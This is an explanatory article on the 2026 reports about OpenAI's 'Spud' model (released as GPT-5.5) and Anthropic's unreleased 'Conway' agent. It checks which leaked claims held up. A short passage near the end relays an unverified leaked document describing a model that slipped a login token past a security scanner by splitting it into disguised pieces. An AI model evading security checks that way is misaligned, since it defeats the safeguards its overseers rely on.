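# OpenAI's "Spud" model and Anthropic's "Conway" agent: the April 2026 reports and what came of them

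## What was reported in April 2026, and what turned out to be true?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. In spring 2026 both were developing software meant to work on a task for hours with little human help, and two names from that work became public before either company had announced a product. Spud was OpenAI's internal codename for its next model. Conway was the name in unreleased Anthropic software for an environment where a Claude agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser) stays available after the user leaves, and where outside events can start it.

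Many readers came across Spud and Conway together, in newsletters and videos that round up the week's AI news. Universe of AI's *GREG BROCKMAN JUST TOLD US EXACTLY WHERE OPENAI IS HEADING* is a typical example. Its first item summarized an interview with Brockman, OpenAI's president, and presented Spud as an entirely new model based on two years of research. The next item reported a leak that Anthropic was testing an always-on agent that could write code, work with the Chrome browser and start working when another online service called it, without a user present.

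That newsletter did not use the name GPT-6, but many others did. *AI News*, a machine-made digest at ccm-design-engineer.netlify.app, listed "Spud (GPT-6?)" next to Conway and gave that spring as Spud's expected release. The blogger at mejba.me described a YouTube thumbnail advertising a confirmed GPT-6, a context window of two million tokens and a release on 14 April. The blogger tried to check the video's claims against primary sources and could verify "maybe three" of them.

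### The short answers

Spud was real, and OpenAI released it on 23 April 2026 as GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* linked the codename to the product the same day. The thumbnail was wrong about the name, the date and the context window, which was at most half the promised size. OpenAI released the first model it named GPT-6, GPT-6 Astra, in September.

The outcome for Conway is less clear. The original report, TestingCatalog's *Anthropic tests its own always-on "Conway" agent*, included images and short recordings of the unreleased interface, so it clearly had some basis. But it hedged almost every statement about what the software could do. For example, TestingCatalog wrote that Conway "seems to be able to" run Claude's coding tool, while the Universe of AI newsletter said without qualification that it "can".

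No product named Conway had appeared on Anthropic's pages by early December 2026. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide published on 13 November, covers the kind of software Conway was reported to be: agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. The product menu on that page includes Claude Code, Claude Cowork, Claude Duet and Claude Tag, but not Conway. The missing name is weak evidence about what happened to the underlying work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes Duet, which opened to a waiting list on 21 October, as an app that keeps working after the user steps away. Anthropic could have reused parts of Conway in Duet or other products without telling anyone.

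### How such systems work

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful". Companies charge by the token. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists a price for developers of $5 per million tokens that the model reads and $30 per million that it writes, so a job with 200,000 tokens of reading and 20,000 of writing costs $1.60. Long jobs can cost considerably more than the number of documents suggests, because the model has to reread much of the material at every step.

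The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. GPT-5.5 had a window of 400,000 tokens in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and of one million for developers who connect their own software to the model. A 300-page novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, so the smaller window holds about three of them, but a long coding session fills it with files, error messages and test results. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that each summary can lose details such as why an earlier repair failed. A model that has lost that detail may well try the same repair again.

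In an interview that the journalist Alex Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman explained Spud by describing the stages of training. Pretraining comes first and takes the most effort. In this stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. For example, it receives "The capital of France is", and training adjusts it until "Paris" becomes the likely next word. The resulting base model has learned a lot about the world but is not yet a good assistant. If asked a question, it may respond with more questions, as if continuing a page of exam problems. A company can build and release several models from one base model.

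Brockman called Spud "a new base", and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* describes it as OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. If that is right, the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were improved versions of older base models, which helps explain why people expected a bigger version number this time.

Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For example, the model might try twenty fixes for a bug in a program. A computer runs the program's tests on each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of fix that passed. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI began with mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. It has since moved towards more open-ended work, where another AI can grade an attempt against written criteria, though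 poems remain hard to grade.

The last stage is training for behaviour, which Brockman called "the last mile". It covers habits that matter to users even when the answer is correct, such as keeping to the requested format or asking before deleting a folder.

An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. If you ask a chatbot why a shop's checkout page is failing, it will list likely causes, whereas an agent can open the error log, find the faulty file, change it, run the tests and start over if they fail. The model only produces text, including requests to use a tool. The software around it, called the harness, carries out those requests, feeds back the results and manages the model's memory. Claude Code and Codex each pair a model with a harness for programming.

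Spud was a model, and Conway, as far as anyone outside Anthropic could tell, was mostly a harness. That difference matters more than which company was behind each one. A better model gets further into a job before it makes a mistake it cannot recover from. A better harness gives the same model somewhere to keep notes and a way to wait for an email and resume when it arrives. An agent that works for a long time needs both, so a test score for "the model" on a long job is partly a score for the harness.

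### Why both companies wanted agents that work for longer

The commercial reason was business customers. An employee using a chatbot still has to move each answer into the spreadsheet or the codebase. An agent that finishes the job saves more of the employee's time, so it is worth more to the company. It also uses many more tokens, which makes it more expensive to run. That is presumably why OpenAI stressed at the launch of GPT-5.5 that it needed fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same Codex tasks.

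By early 2026 Anthropic was ahead in this business, largely thanks to Claude Code and to Cowork, a similar agent for work with files and other tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told employees that Anthropic's success was a "wake-up call" and warned them against "side quests". The previous year OpenAI had launched a video generator, a web browser and shopping features, and had announced a hardware device. Current and former employees told the Journal that the company had lost focus by running so many projects at once, and that it moved computing power between teams at short notice.

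The Next Web reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion. In mid-April, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported a consistent statement from Anthropic that the figure had passed $30 billion and more than tripled since the end of 2025. This growth does not by itself show that Anthropic was taking customers from OpenAI, since demand for these tools was rising across the industry.

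Brockman's account is better evidence, because he had reason to play the problem down. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models had done very well in programming competitions but had never been exposed to the messy code in real companies, and that "we were behind" in that area. From about mid-2025, a team worked to close the gap by building training environments that imitate real software work, including its interruptions. He thought OpenAI had since caught up and that people who compared the tools directly tended to prefer OpenAI's, but he conceded a weakness in building front ends, the parts of programs that users see.

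The results OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 a few weeks later only partly support what Brockman said. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, against 69.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of problems from real software projects, Opus 4.7 still led by 64.3% to 58.6%. SWE-Bench Pro is closer to the weakness Brockman had described.

OpenAI's other response was to combine its products. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a plan for a "superapp" that would join ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's Atlas browser in one desktop app. Anthropic already had its chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork in a single app. The Decoder and Quartz both presented the plan as a way to compete with Anthropic, but they relied on the Journal's reporting, so they don't count as separate confirmation. Simo, however, confirmed the plan publicly.

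Brockman cared more about the software that would run underneath the app. OpenAI had several slightly different harnesses, and he wanted one, with a shared memory, that the company could use for any kind of work. He said OpenAI gave up video generation as a product because it did not have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its user.

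He expected to deliver the complete app "over the next couple of months", but it took about three. On 9 July OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app with a built-in browser, and said it would retire Atlas. Bonifacic (2026) called it the "long-awaited super app" in *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*. The Next Web had written in April that OpenAI was building the superapp around GPT-5.5, but the app's new agent, ChatGPT Work, ran on a newer model, GPT-5.6.

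That agent resembles the reports about Conway more than those about Spud. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it can keep working on a project for hours, and its Scheduled Tasks can start at a set time or in response to an event, such as feedback arriving by email. So within about three months of the Conway leak, OpenAI was selling an agent that could start work without a person there to prompt it.

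Anthropic's motives are harder to document, because it had not announced or explained Conway. TestingCatalog's first report compared Conway with OpenClaw, an independent agent platform whose founder had gone to work for OpenAI, and suggested that Anthropic wanted something similar with closer ties to Claude. Its follow-up, *Anthropic likely tests managed 24/7 AI agents for Businesses*, suggested that Conway was meant for businesses. It pointed to a security check on the messages that could wake the agent and argued that nobody builds such a thing for casual personal use. This second guess is plausible given where Anthropic's money came from, but the security check is weak evidence for it, because any agent that strangers can wake over the internet needs one.

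### Timeline

- 24 March 2026: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tells staff about Spud in a memo.
- Early April 2026: TestingCatalog publishes its first report on Conway.
- 23 April 2026: OpenAI releases Spud as GPT-5.5.
- 9 July 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and the combined ChatGPT desktop app.
- September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- 21 October 2026: Anthropic opens a preview of Claude Duet.
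- 13 November 2026: Anthropic publishes its guide to always-on agents.
- Early December 2026: Anthropic's known products still include none named Conway.

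## Where did the Spud reports come from, and which claims held up?

Before the release, nearly everything reliable about Spud came from three OpenAI executives: Altman, Brockman and chief revenue officer Denise Dresser. They gave few specifics, and most of what they said turned out to be accurate. The more specific claims, such as a two-million-token context window and a 14 April launch, came from videos and websites, and none traces back to a named person at OpenAI.

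### Altman's message to staff

On Tuesday 24 March 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI had completed the initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud. The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported the message that day. In the same message, Altman said he was giving up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and data centres, and that the company would close Sora, its video-generation app.

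The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* contains the phrases that later articles repeated. Altman expected a "very strong model" in "a few weeks" that could "really accelerate the economy". The published quotations don't include a product name, size or exact date.

Other writers soon gave a date for the end of pretraining. Ahmed (2026), the mejba.me blogger who had tried to verify the GPT-6 video, lists it in *GPT-6 (Spud)* as confirmed for 24 March. But that is the date of the message, and pretraining had already ended by then, perhaps that morning or perhaps earlier. On 12 March Altman had told an infrastructure summit that he hoped the model OpenAI was training in Abilene, Texas, would be the best in the world. If he meant Spud, pretraining ended within the next twelve days. Thompson (2026), in *GPT 6*, a running collection of statements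 about the model, thinks Altman probably meant the later GPT-6. The exact day matters mainly because people used it to calculate a launch date.

### The closure of Sora

OpenAI confirmed the closure publicly on the day of Altman's message. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that it came six months after the standalone app launched. OpenAI and Disney were also ending their partnership, under which Disney had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

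Many of the rumour articles mentioned Sora to show how important Spud was, and they tended to get the connection wrong. According to the longer quotations from The Information in Parekh, *AI: OpenAI trims AI Applications down to 'AGI' basics*, Altman told staff that closing Sora would free computing power to run Spud. Running a model means using it to answer users' requests, which is separate from training it. Geeky Gadgets, a site that often turns YouTube videos into articles, instead wrote that OpenAI had moved Sora's resources to Spud's development and had also ended the Disney deal to free computing power. But The Information's source said Disney dropped its investment because OpenAI was closing Sora.

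The closing dates also fit poorly with the idea that OpenAI shut down Sora to build Spud. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 26 April as the last day for Sora's app and website and 24 September for the version developers connect to their own software. OpenAI released Spud on 23 April, while the Sora app was still running. OpenAI may have cut Sora's share of the chips before then, but it had finished pretraining Spud before it announced the closure.

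Altman explained the decision mostly in terms of computing power. In a 2 April interview quoted by Thompson, he said that he loved Sora but that OpenAI needed to concentrate its capacity on the next generation of models and the agents they would power. Brockman told Kantrowitz that there was also a technical reason, because Sora's models belong to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series and work on one does little for the other. OpenAI kept image generation in ChatGPT because it uses the GPT architecture, and continued some of the Sora research for robotics.

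### What Brockman and Dresser promised

Kantrowitz published the podcast version of the Brockman interview on 1 April. Asked what Spud would do that existing models could not, Brockman said it would solve much harder problems, follow instructions better and understand more of the context. He used the phrase "big model smell", the field's term for the impression that a larger model grasps what people want without a long explanation. He also expected OpenAI's models to solve more open-ended problems "over way longer time horizons".

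That last phrase is the origin of the claim that Spud was a model for long tasks. Brockman's forecast was presumably sincere, but he didn't say how long the tasks would be or how often the model would succeed at them. He also said that some people would find the model "night and day different", while others would notice little because a lack of intelligence had not been holding them back, so it is hard to think of a result that would have contradicted him.

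Brockman played down any single release, saying that Spud would be an early version of what was coming and that OpenAI would keep improving it. Newsletters tended to leave this out or to link other projects to the model. Universe of AI, for example, reported that OpenAI was building an automated junior researcher on top of Spud. In the interview, Kantrowitz brought up the automated researcher as a separate project due in the fall, and Brockman did not connect the two in his answer.

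The next document was Dresser's memo on second-quarter strategy, leaked to The Verge in mid-April. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products* summarizes it. Dresser wrote that Spud would make all of OpenAI's core products "significantly better". She said early customers had seen stronger reasoning, a better understanding of their intentions and of how parts of a job depend on each other, and more reliable results in production.

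A head of sales has obvious reasons to write this, and the memo contains no measurements. Its mention of early customers is more informative because it means people outside OpenAI were already using the model. OpenAI confirmed this at launch, writing that nearly 200 early-access partners had given feedback. Around 20 April, the newsletter Natural 20 (2026) relayed a different claim, that OpenAI was quietly testing Spud on ordinary ChatGPT users by giving some of them the new model and comparing the results. OpenAI's announcement does not mention such a test.

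Most of the memo was about business, particularly Anthropic. Dresser argued that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power and that its customers were noticing slowdowns and outages. She also disputed the $30 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported. OpenAI estimated that this figure was about $8 billion too high, because Anthropic counted the full price of sales made through Amazon and Google, including the share those companies kept. OpenAI left Microsoft's share out when it counted its own sales through Microsoft. The dispute was therefore over accounting methods, and both companies could have been reporting their sales honestly, but their revenue figures are not directly comparable.

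### What the videos and websites added

Some commentators stayed close to what OpenAI's executives had said. Geeky Gadgets summarized a video by Wes Roth, who thought Spud might become GPT-5.5 or GPT-6. It also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed technical details such as the model's size. The digest from ccm-design-engineer.netlify.app even reported a source's opinion that Spud improved on GPT-5.4 but did not yet match Anthropic's best models.

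The same site's article on a video by the channel AI Master made much bolder claims. It called the model "ChatGPT 6 Spud" and credited it with a context window of two million tokens, better memory and the ability to learn from users during conversations. The last claim looks like a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning, which happens before a model reaches the public. Brockman had not said that a released model would change itself as people talked to it, and OpenAI did not say so in April either. The German newsletter AInauten picked up the AI Master story on 21 April, a week after the rumoured launch date had passed.

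The memory claim has an older and more respectable source, Altman himself. According to Thompson's collection, he told CNBC in August 2025 that GPT-6 would adapt to its users and that "people want memory". People who decided that Spud was GPT-6 seem to have assumed that these plans applied to Spud. Ahmed rated his confidence in a big memory upgrade at eight out of ten, citing how often Altman had talked about it. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 doesn't mention such an upgrade.

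#### The "leaked" specifications

The earliest traceable page with all of the most popular numbers is *GPT-6 revealed* (Anna, 2026), a blog post from CometAPI, a company that resells access to AI models. Anna wrote on 7 April that GPT-6, codenamed Spud, might come out on 14 April with a context window of two million tokens and 40% better performance than GPT-5.4. She gave a price of $2.50 per million tokens read and $12 per million written. She attributed the details to a "leaked spec sheet", but did not show it or name whoever leaked it.

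The text was probably translated from Chinese at some point. It measures the context window in Chinese characters, uses *Dream of the Red Chamber* as its example of a long book, and once leaves "two million" in Chinese notation. There may be an earlier Chinese article, and whoever wrote it may have had a source or made up the numbers. Anna also contradicted herself in the post by calling 14 April the expected date, then giving April to May as the most probable time for early access and May to June for a broader release.

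Ahmed offered a simpler explanation for the launch date than a leak, which is that someone could have calculated it. He estimated that OpenAI usually releases a model three to six weeks after pretraining ends, and three weeks from 24 March is 14 April. This is plausible, though Ahmed didn't identify anyone who had done the calculation, and the starting date came from a misreading of the memo. The actual release fell within the window he calculated, which ran to 5 May, so the method worked quite well as a rough guide.

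He made a similar argument for the two-million-token window. Google's Gemini 3.1 Ultra already had one that size, he wrote, and OpenAI would not want to launch with less. He gave this rumour seven out of ten. The argument about competition was reasonable, but the prediction was wrong. People repeating the figure also disagreed about how large the earlier window was. Anna called two million double GPT-5.4's window, Ahmed thought GPT-5.4 had about 400,000 tokens, and AI Illustrated Series, in *Is GPT‑6 a Technical Leap or a Financial Liability for OpenAI?*, started from 128,000. Anna's starting point was right. The Information had reported before GPT-5.4 came out that its window would hold up to a million tokens.

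The two-million figure came back in June, when eWeek's *GPT-5.6 Rumors* (2026) reported rumours of a context window that large for GPT-5.6. In the summer, people who post leaks on X said Astra would have 1.5 million. Both models turned out to have 1.05 million, according to EvoLink's *GPT-6 Release Dates* (2026). EvoLink also resells access to models, but it was one of the few to check the old rumours after Astra's launch.

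The claim of a 40% improvement can't be traced back further than Anna's post, and its meaning is unclear. GPT-5.4 scored 75.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so a score 40% higher would be 105%, which is impossible. The claim could also mean that the new model would fail 40% less often. GPT-5.5 failed about 31% less often than GPT-5.4 on that test, and only about 2% less often on SWE-Bench Pro. Neither reading gives a 40% improvement on these two coding tests, although coding was one of the areas where Anna promised it.

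#### Size, chips and an "AGI score"

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values set during training. OpenAI has not published the number for GPT-5.5. *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release?*, from Lao Guo's Learning Space, put it at five to six trillion without citing a source. In August 2026, 凤凰网's Chinese article *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, whose headline gives GPT-6 ten trillion parameters, described Spud as about "4T token", which seems to confuse a model's size with the amount of text it reads. The two figures for Spud don't agree, and there is no good reason to prefer either.

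Lao Guo's article also says OpenAI trained the model on roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That number may come indirectly from a March 2024 post on X by Kyle Corbitt, a former Google engineer, which Thompson's page preserves. Corbitt wrote that a Microsoft engineer working on the computers for training GPT-6 had complained to him that putting more than 100,000 H100s in one state would bring down the power grid. Someone who thought Spud was GPT-6 could have reused the number. The article is wrong about the chip, because OpenAI wrote that it trained GPT-5.5 on Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 systems. OpenAI did not say how many it used.

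The "AGI score" is the easiest invention to trace. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Nvidia's chief executive that the industry had already achieved it. Brockman called the question more of a feeling than science and said that by his own definition he was "basically like 70-80% there". He was talking about existing technology and did not mention Spud. BestHub, a site that republishes condensed versions of other articles, then listed an "AGI completion score of 70‑80" among the core specifications of the coming GPT-6. Lao Guo's article, also on BestHub, later presented the score as the result of an internal OpenAI evaluation.

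### Launches that did not happen

Some websites went further and reported the release as news. *GPT-6 Multimodal Launch Details* (2026), the earliest example, is dated 15 March, before any report about Spud. It describes "today's announcements" of a GPT-6 with a context window of ten million tokens and lists 2 April as the start of access for business customers. So invented GPT-6 launches were already online when The Information reported the codename, which mostly gave later ones a name to use.

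Most of the later pages used the date and numbers from the supposed specification sheet. PixelMind AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6* begins "OpenAI today launched GPT-6" and repeats the 40% and the two million tokens. It prints the prices as ".50" and "2" per million tokens, which is what a script would leave of "$2.50" and "$12" if it treated "$2" and "$1" as placeholders and deleted them, so software probably assembled the page without anyone reading it. The AI Illustrated Series article also says OpenAI unveiled the model on 14 April, but gives its codename as "Potato", which would make sense if "Spud" had been translated into another language and back.

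Lao Guo's article compares GPT-6 "Spud" in detail with other models, including GPT-5.5. Spud was in fact GPT-5.5, so the article compares the model with itself. It gives GPT-6 about 78% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GPT-5.5 about 72%. The real GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%, higher than the article's figure for either model.

When 14 April passed without an announcement from OpenAI, at least one site moved the date. The Argus Report's *OpenAI's 'Spud' Lands* acknowledges the silence, then describes an announcement on 16 April, which did not take place either. BestHub's *Is GPT-6 Coming Soon?* (2026) checked OpenAI's website on 15 April and found no confirmed release date for GPT-6, though BestHub also published two of the false launch stories.

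The confusion continued after the real release. On 23 July, three months after GPT-5.5 came out, 新浪网's *OpenAI最强AI模型* (2026) relayed an unverified document about GPT-6 and still gave that model's codename as Spud.

### The claims against OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and Codex on 23 April, 30 days after Altman's message. A day later, it released the model through its API, which lets outside developers use it in their own software. The table compares the main claims with what OpenAI announced.

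| Claim about Spud | Traced back to | What OpenAI announced or did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release within "a few weeks" | Altman, 24 March | Released after 30 days | Right |
| Better at harder and longer tasks | Brockman, 1 April | Gains over GPT-5.4 on coding tasks that take people a median of about 20 hours | Right, but vague |
| Already in use by early customers | Dresser, mid-April | Feedback from nearly 200 partners before release | Right |
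| Product name GPT-6 | Commentators; stated as fact by Anna, 7 April | GPT-5.5 | Wrong |
| Launch on 14 April | Anna, 7 April | 23 April | Wrong |
| Context window of 2 million tokens | Anna, 7 April | 1 million in the API, 400,000 in Codex | Wrong |
| Price of $2.50 and $12 per million tokens | Anna, 7 April | $5 and $30 | Wrong |
| 40% better than GPT-5.4 | Anna, 7 April | No overall figure; smaller gains on coding tests | Never confirmed |
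| 5–6 trillion parameters | Lao Guo's Learning Space | No figure | Never confirmed |
| Trained on about 100,000 H100 chips | Lao Guo's Learning Space; perhaps a 2024 post on X | GB200 and GB300 systems; no number | Chip wrong, number never confirmed |
| "AGI completion" of 70–80% | Brockman's remark about AI in general | No such score | Wrong |
| Superapp launched with the model | Videos and false launch pages | Combined desktop app on 9 July | Wrong about the date |

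The last row shows that debunking can also go wrong. Ahmed gave the superapp rumour one out of ten, comparing it to fan fiction with no credible sourcing. But Simo and Brockman had already confirmed the plan in public, and only the date was invented. Ahmed therefore put more trust in the false claim about a two-million-token window than in the real plan for an app. He judged each rumour by how sensible it sounded, which worked less well than finding out who had said it first.

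### Why "longer tasks" did little to identify the model

Spud did handle longer tasks, as reported, but the same claim would have been true of nearly any OpenAI model that year. Before GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March, The Information reported that the model was better at tasks lasting up to a few hours. A person with knowledge of the model said it was better at remembering the details of a request and what it was allowed to do over many steps.

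Brockman was the first to make this promise about GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's launch material then repeated it. In that material, the chief executive of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said the model stayed on task "for significantly longer without stopping early". On 1 August, in a report that Thompson quotes, The Information said that Astra would have "improved abilities to complete long-running tasks", this time with several agents working together. When Astra came out in September, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) presented it as a step towards agents that do complex professional work on their own.

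All of this could be true, since each model may well have worked for longer than the one before. But readers who heard in April that the next model was for long tasks learned almost nothing about whether it would be a small update or a new generation. To tell, they would have needed task lengths and success rates measured the same way for the old and new models, and none of the reports before the release included them.

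## Was Spud GPT-6?

Spud became GPT-5.5, and the model OpenAI named GPT-6 came out 19 weeks later. It was still reasonable in early April to guess that Spud would be GPT-6, because Brockman's description of it had made a new whole number seem likely and OpenAI had published no numbering rule from which people could have known otherwise.

### Why people expected a 6

The best argument for the guess that Spud was GPT-6 was Brockman's phrase "a new base". He told Kantrowitz that he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the chips and software for big training runs. People could reasonably expect that much work to lead to a whole new version number rather than an increase of 0.1.

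Altman had also prepared people for an early GPT-6 by telling CNBC in August 2025 that it would follow GPT-5 sooner than GPT-5 had followed GPT-4. That earlier gap was almost 29 months, so a GPT-6 release in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5, would have been quick but consistent with what he said.

OpenAI's earlier names fit the guess less well. If The Next Web was right that GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, then OpenAI had already given a new base a half number, and it gave GPT-5 a whole number without fully retraining the base. The numbers didn't always rise in order of release either, since GPT-4.1 came out about six weeks after GPT-4.5. Altman had also given a hint in Tokyo in February 2025, when he said (in a translation from Japanese) that GPT-3 and GPT-4 belonged to the pretraining paradigm, while GPT-5 and GPT-6 would use reinforcement learning.

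The Next Web gave no source for its description, and OpenAI did not use it in its launch post. Brockman's interview supports the claim that Spud was a new base model, but not the claim that it was the first since GPT-4.5.

### How one base becomes several products

Brockman expected OpenAI to continue the training stages he described after it released the first version of Spud, doing "much more of each of these steps". Later rounds can start from the existing base, so a company can sell a better model without repeating the most expensive stage.

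A company might finish a base model in March, spend a few weeks training it on coding tasks with reinforcement learning, improve how it interacts with users, and release it in April. If users complain that the model gives up too early on long jobs, researchers might build training tasks that reward finishing, train the model further, and release a second version in June. The two products would have different numbers but share the March base. Something like this probably happened with the five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released within seven months.

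One version number can also cover more than one pretraining run. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, from largest to smallest Sol, Terra and Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI pretrained Luna, and Sol then post-trained it after a researcher gave Sol a rather vague prompt. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the setup already existed from Sol's own training and that Sol had adapted it for the smaller model. He thought the job would have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks without Sol.

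A pretraining run's codename and a product's name refer to different things. When Altman told staff about Spud in March, the model had finished its initial development, but OpenAI had no product yet. Choosing a product's name is a business decision that OpenAI can make very late. On 1 August The Information reported that OpenAI had still not decided whether to call its next model, Astra, GPT-6 or something like GPT-5.7. By then Altman had demonstrated Astra to officials in Washington, and its release was less than five weeks away. If OpenAI settled Spud's name equally late, nobody could have leaked it in early April.

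The date a model finishes training is also a poor predictor of its release date. Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022. OpenAI released it in March 2023, but released Spud only 30 days after Altman's message.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.5

OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 systems, trained it with them and runs it on them. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI, connected so fast that they can work almost like one very large chip. The fast connections matter because a big model doesn't fit on a single GPU, so the company has to spread it over many, which exchange results for every token the model writes.

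GPT-5.5 produced each token as quickly as GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI presented this as an achievement, noting that larger models are often slower to run. This strongly suggests that GPT-5.5 is the larger model, though OpenAI did not say so. Equal speed per token can also mean faster work overall if the newer model needs fewer tokens. At 100 tokens per second, for example, a job takes ten minutes if it needs 60,000 tokens and seven and a half if it needs 45,000.

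OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped reach that speed. OpenAI had been splitting requests into a fixed number of chunks to share work among a GPU's cores, which suits some mixes of long and short requests better than others. Codex analysed several weeks of real traffic and wrote rules for splitting requests more flexibly. OpenAI says the change raised token generation speed by more than 20%.

GPT-5.5 Pro, a more accurate version, cost developers $30 per million tokens read and $180 per million written, six times as much as the ordinary model. The $1.60 job from the first section would cost $9.60 on Pro. Customers could get half off the standard rate through Batch and Flex, or pay two and a half times the standard rate for priority. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.5 cost more per token than GPT-5.4 but argued that it made up for some of the difference by using fewer tokens.

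OpenAI did not disclose Spud's parameter count, the number of chips used to train it, the amount of training data or the total computing power used. Brockman later told Stratechery that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, so OpenAI must have trained Spud on 100,000 or fewer. The rumoured figure of roughly 100,000 could therefore be about right, even though the rumour named the wrong chip. But this limit is of little use for estimating total computing power unless the length of the training is also known.

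### GPT-5.6 and a codename that would not go away

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at first only a small group of partners could use it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the US government had asked for the limited preview and that the company had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI also objected to this process becoming the normal way to release models. A post on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, gave 9 July as the date for wider access.

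OpenAI has not said whether GPT-5.6 uses Spud's base. *The Sol Also Rises*, a newsletter post, presumes that it does. The timing and price are consistent with this, since the preview began nine weeks after GPT-5.5 came out and Sol cost the same per token. Two of the main additions would also not have needed a new base. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a "max" setting that gives the model more time to reason and an "ultra" setting that starts several agents in parallel.

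This is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI could have been pretraining another base for months, and it can set whatever prices it likes. It also planned to run Sol at up to 750 tokens per second on chips from Cerebras, an Nvidia competitor. The newsletter found this surprising partly because it assumed that Sol shared a base with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had designed for Nvidia's systems, but the plan could equally be a small reason to doubt that assumption. A shared base still seems more likely than not for Sol, but probably not for Luna, given its separate pretraining.

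The unverified GPT-6 document that 新浪网 relayed in July, which gave Spud as the codename, came from an account on X. According to the document, the model sometimes solved the unit distance problem, an old question about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The document also described a model that got a login token past a security scanner by splitting the token into two disguised pieces and rejoining them later.

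The codename was wrong, but the document could still have been real. On 1 August OpenAI announced new mathematical results from an internal version of Astra, so someone may have leaked tests of Astra and someone else may have added the only codename they knew. Nobody has confirmed this.

### Astra's release date and its base

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A limited set of organizations got access that day, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that Astra's hacking abilities might reach "critical", the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

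If OpenAI built Astra on Spud's base, the people who guessed in April that Spud was GPT-6 were partly right. OpenAI has not officially said whether it did. When Stratechery asked Brockman whether Astra was a new pretraining run, he declined to discuss its internal details or architecture.

A new base is still the more likely explanation. OpenAI wrote that Astra brought together "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", an odd way to describe a model that reused an existing base unchanged. It also told reporters that Astra came from its largest training run ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Some doubt remains, since a "training run" could include a lot of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could have started from Spud's base and pretrained it further.

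Altman's comment on 12 March about a model in training in Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site, may also be relevant. If he meant Astra, OpenAI was already training it before he told staff that Spud's initial development was complete, and the two almost certainly have separate base models. But he could have meant Spud, because OpenAI has not said where it trained that model.

### Why 5.5 and then 6?

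OpenAI did not explain the number in either model's announcement. It came closest to giving a rule when it introduced a new naming system with GPT-5.6. The number identifies a model's generation, and names such as Sol and Luna identify levels of capability that OpenAI can update separately.

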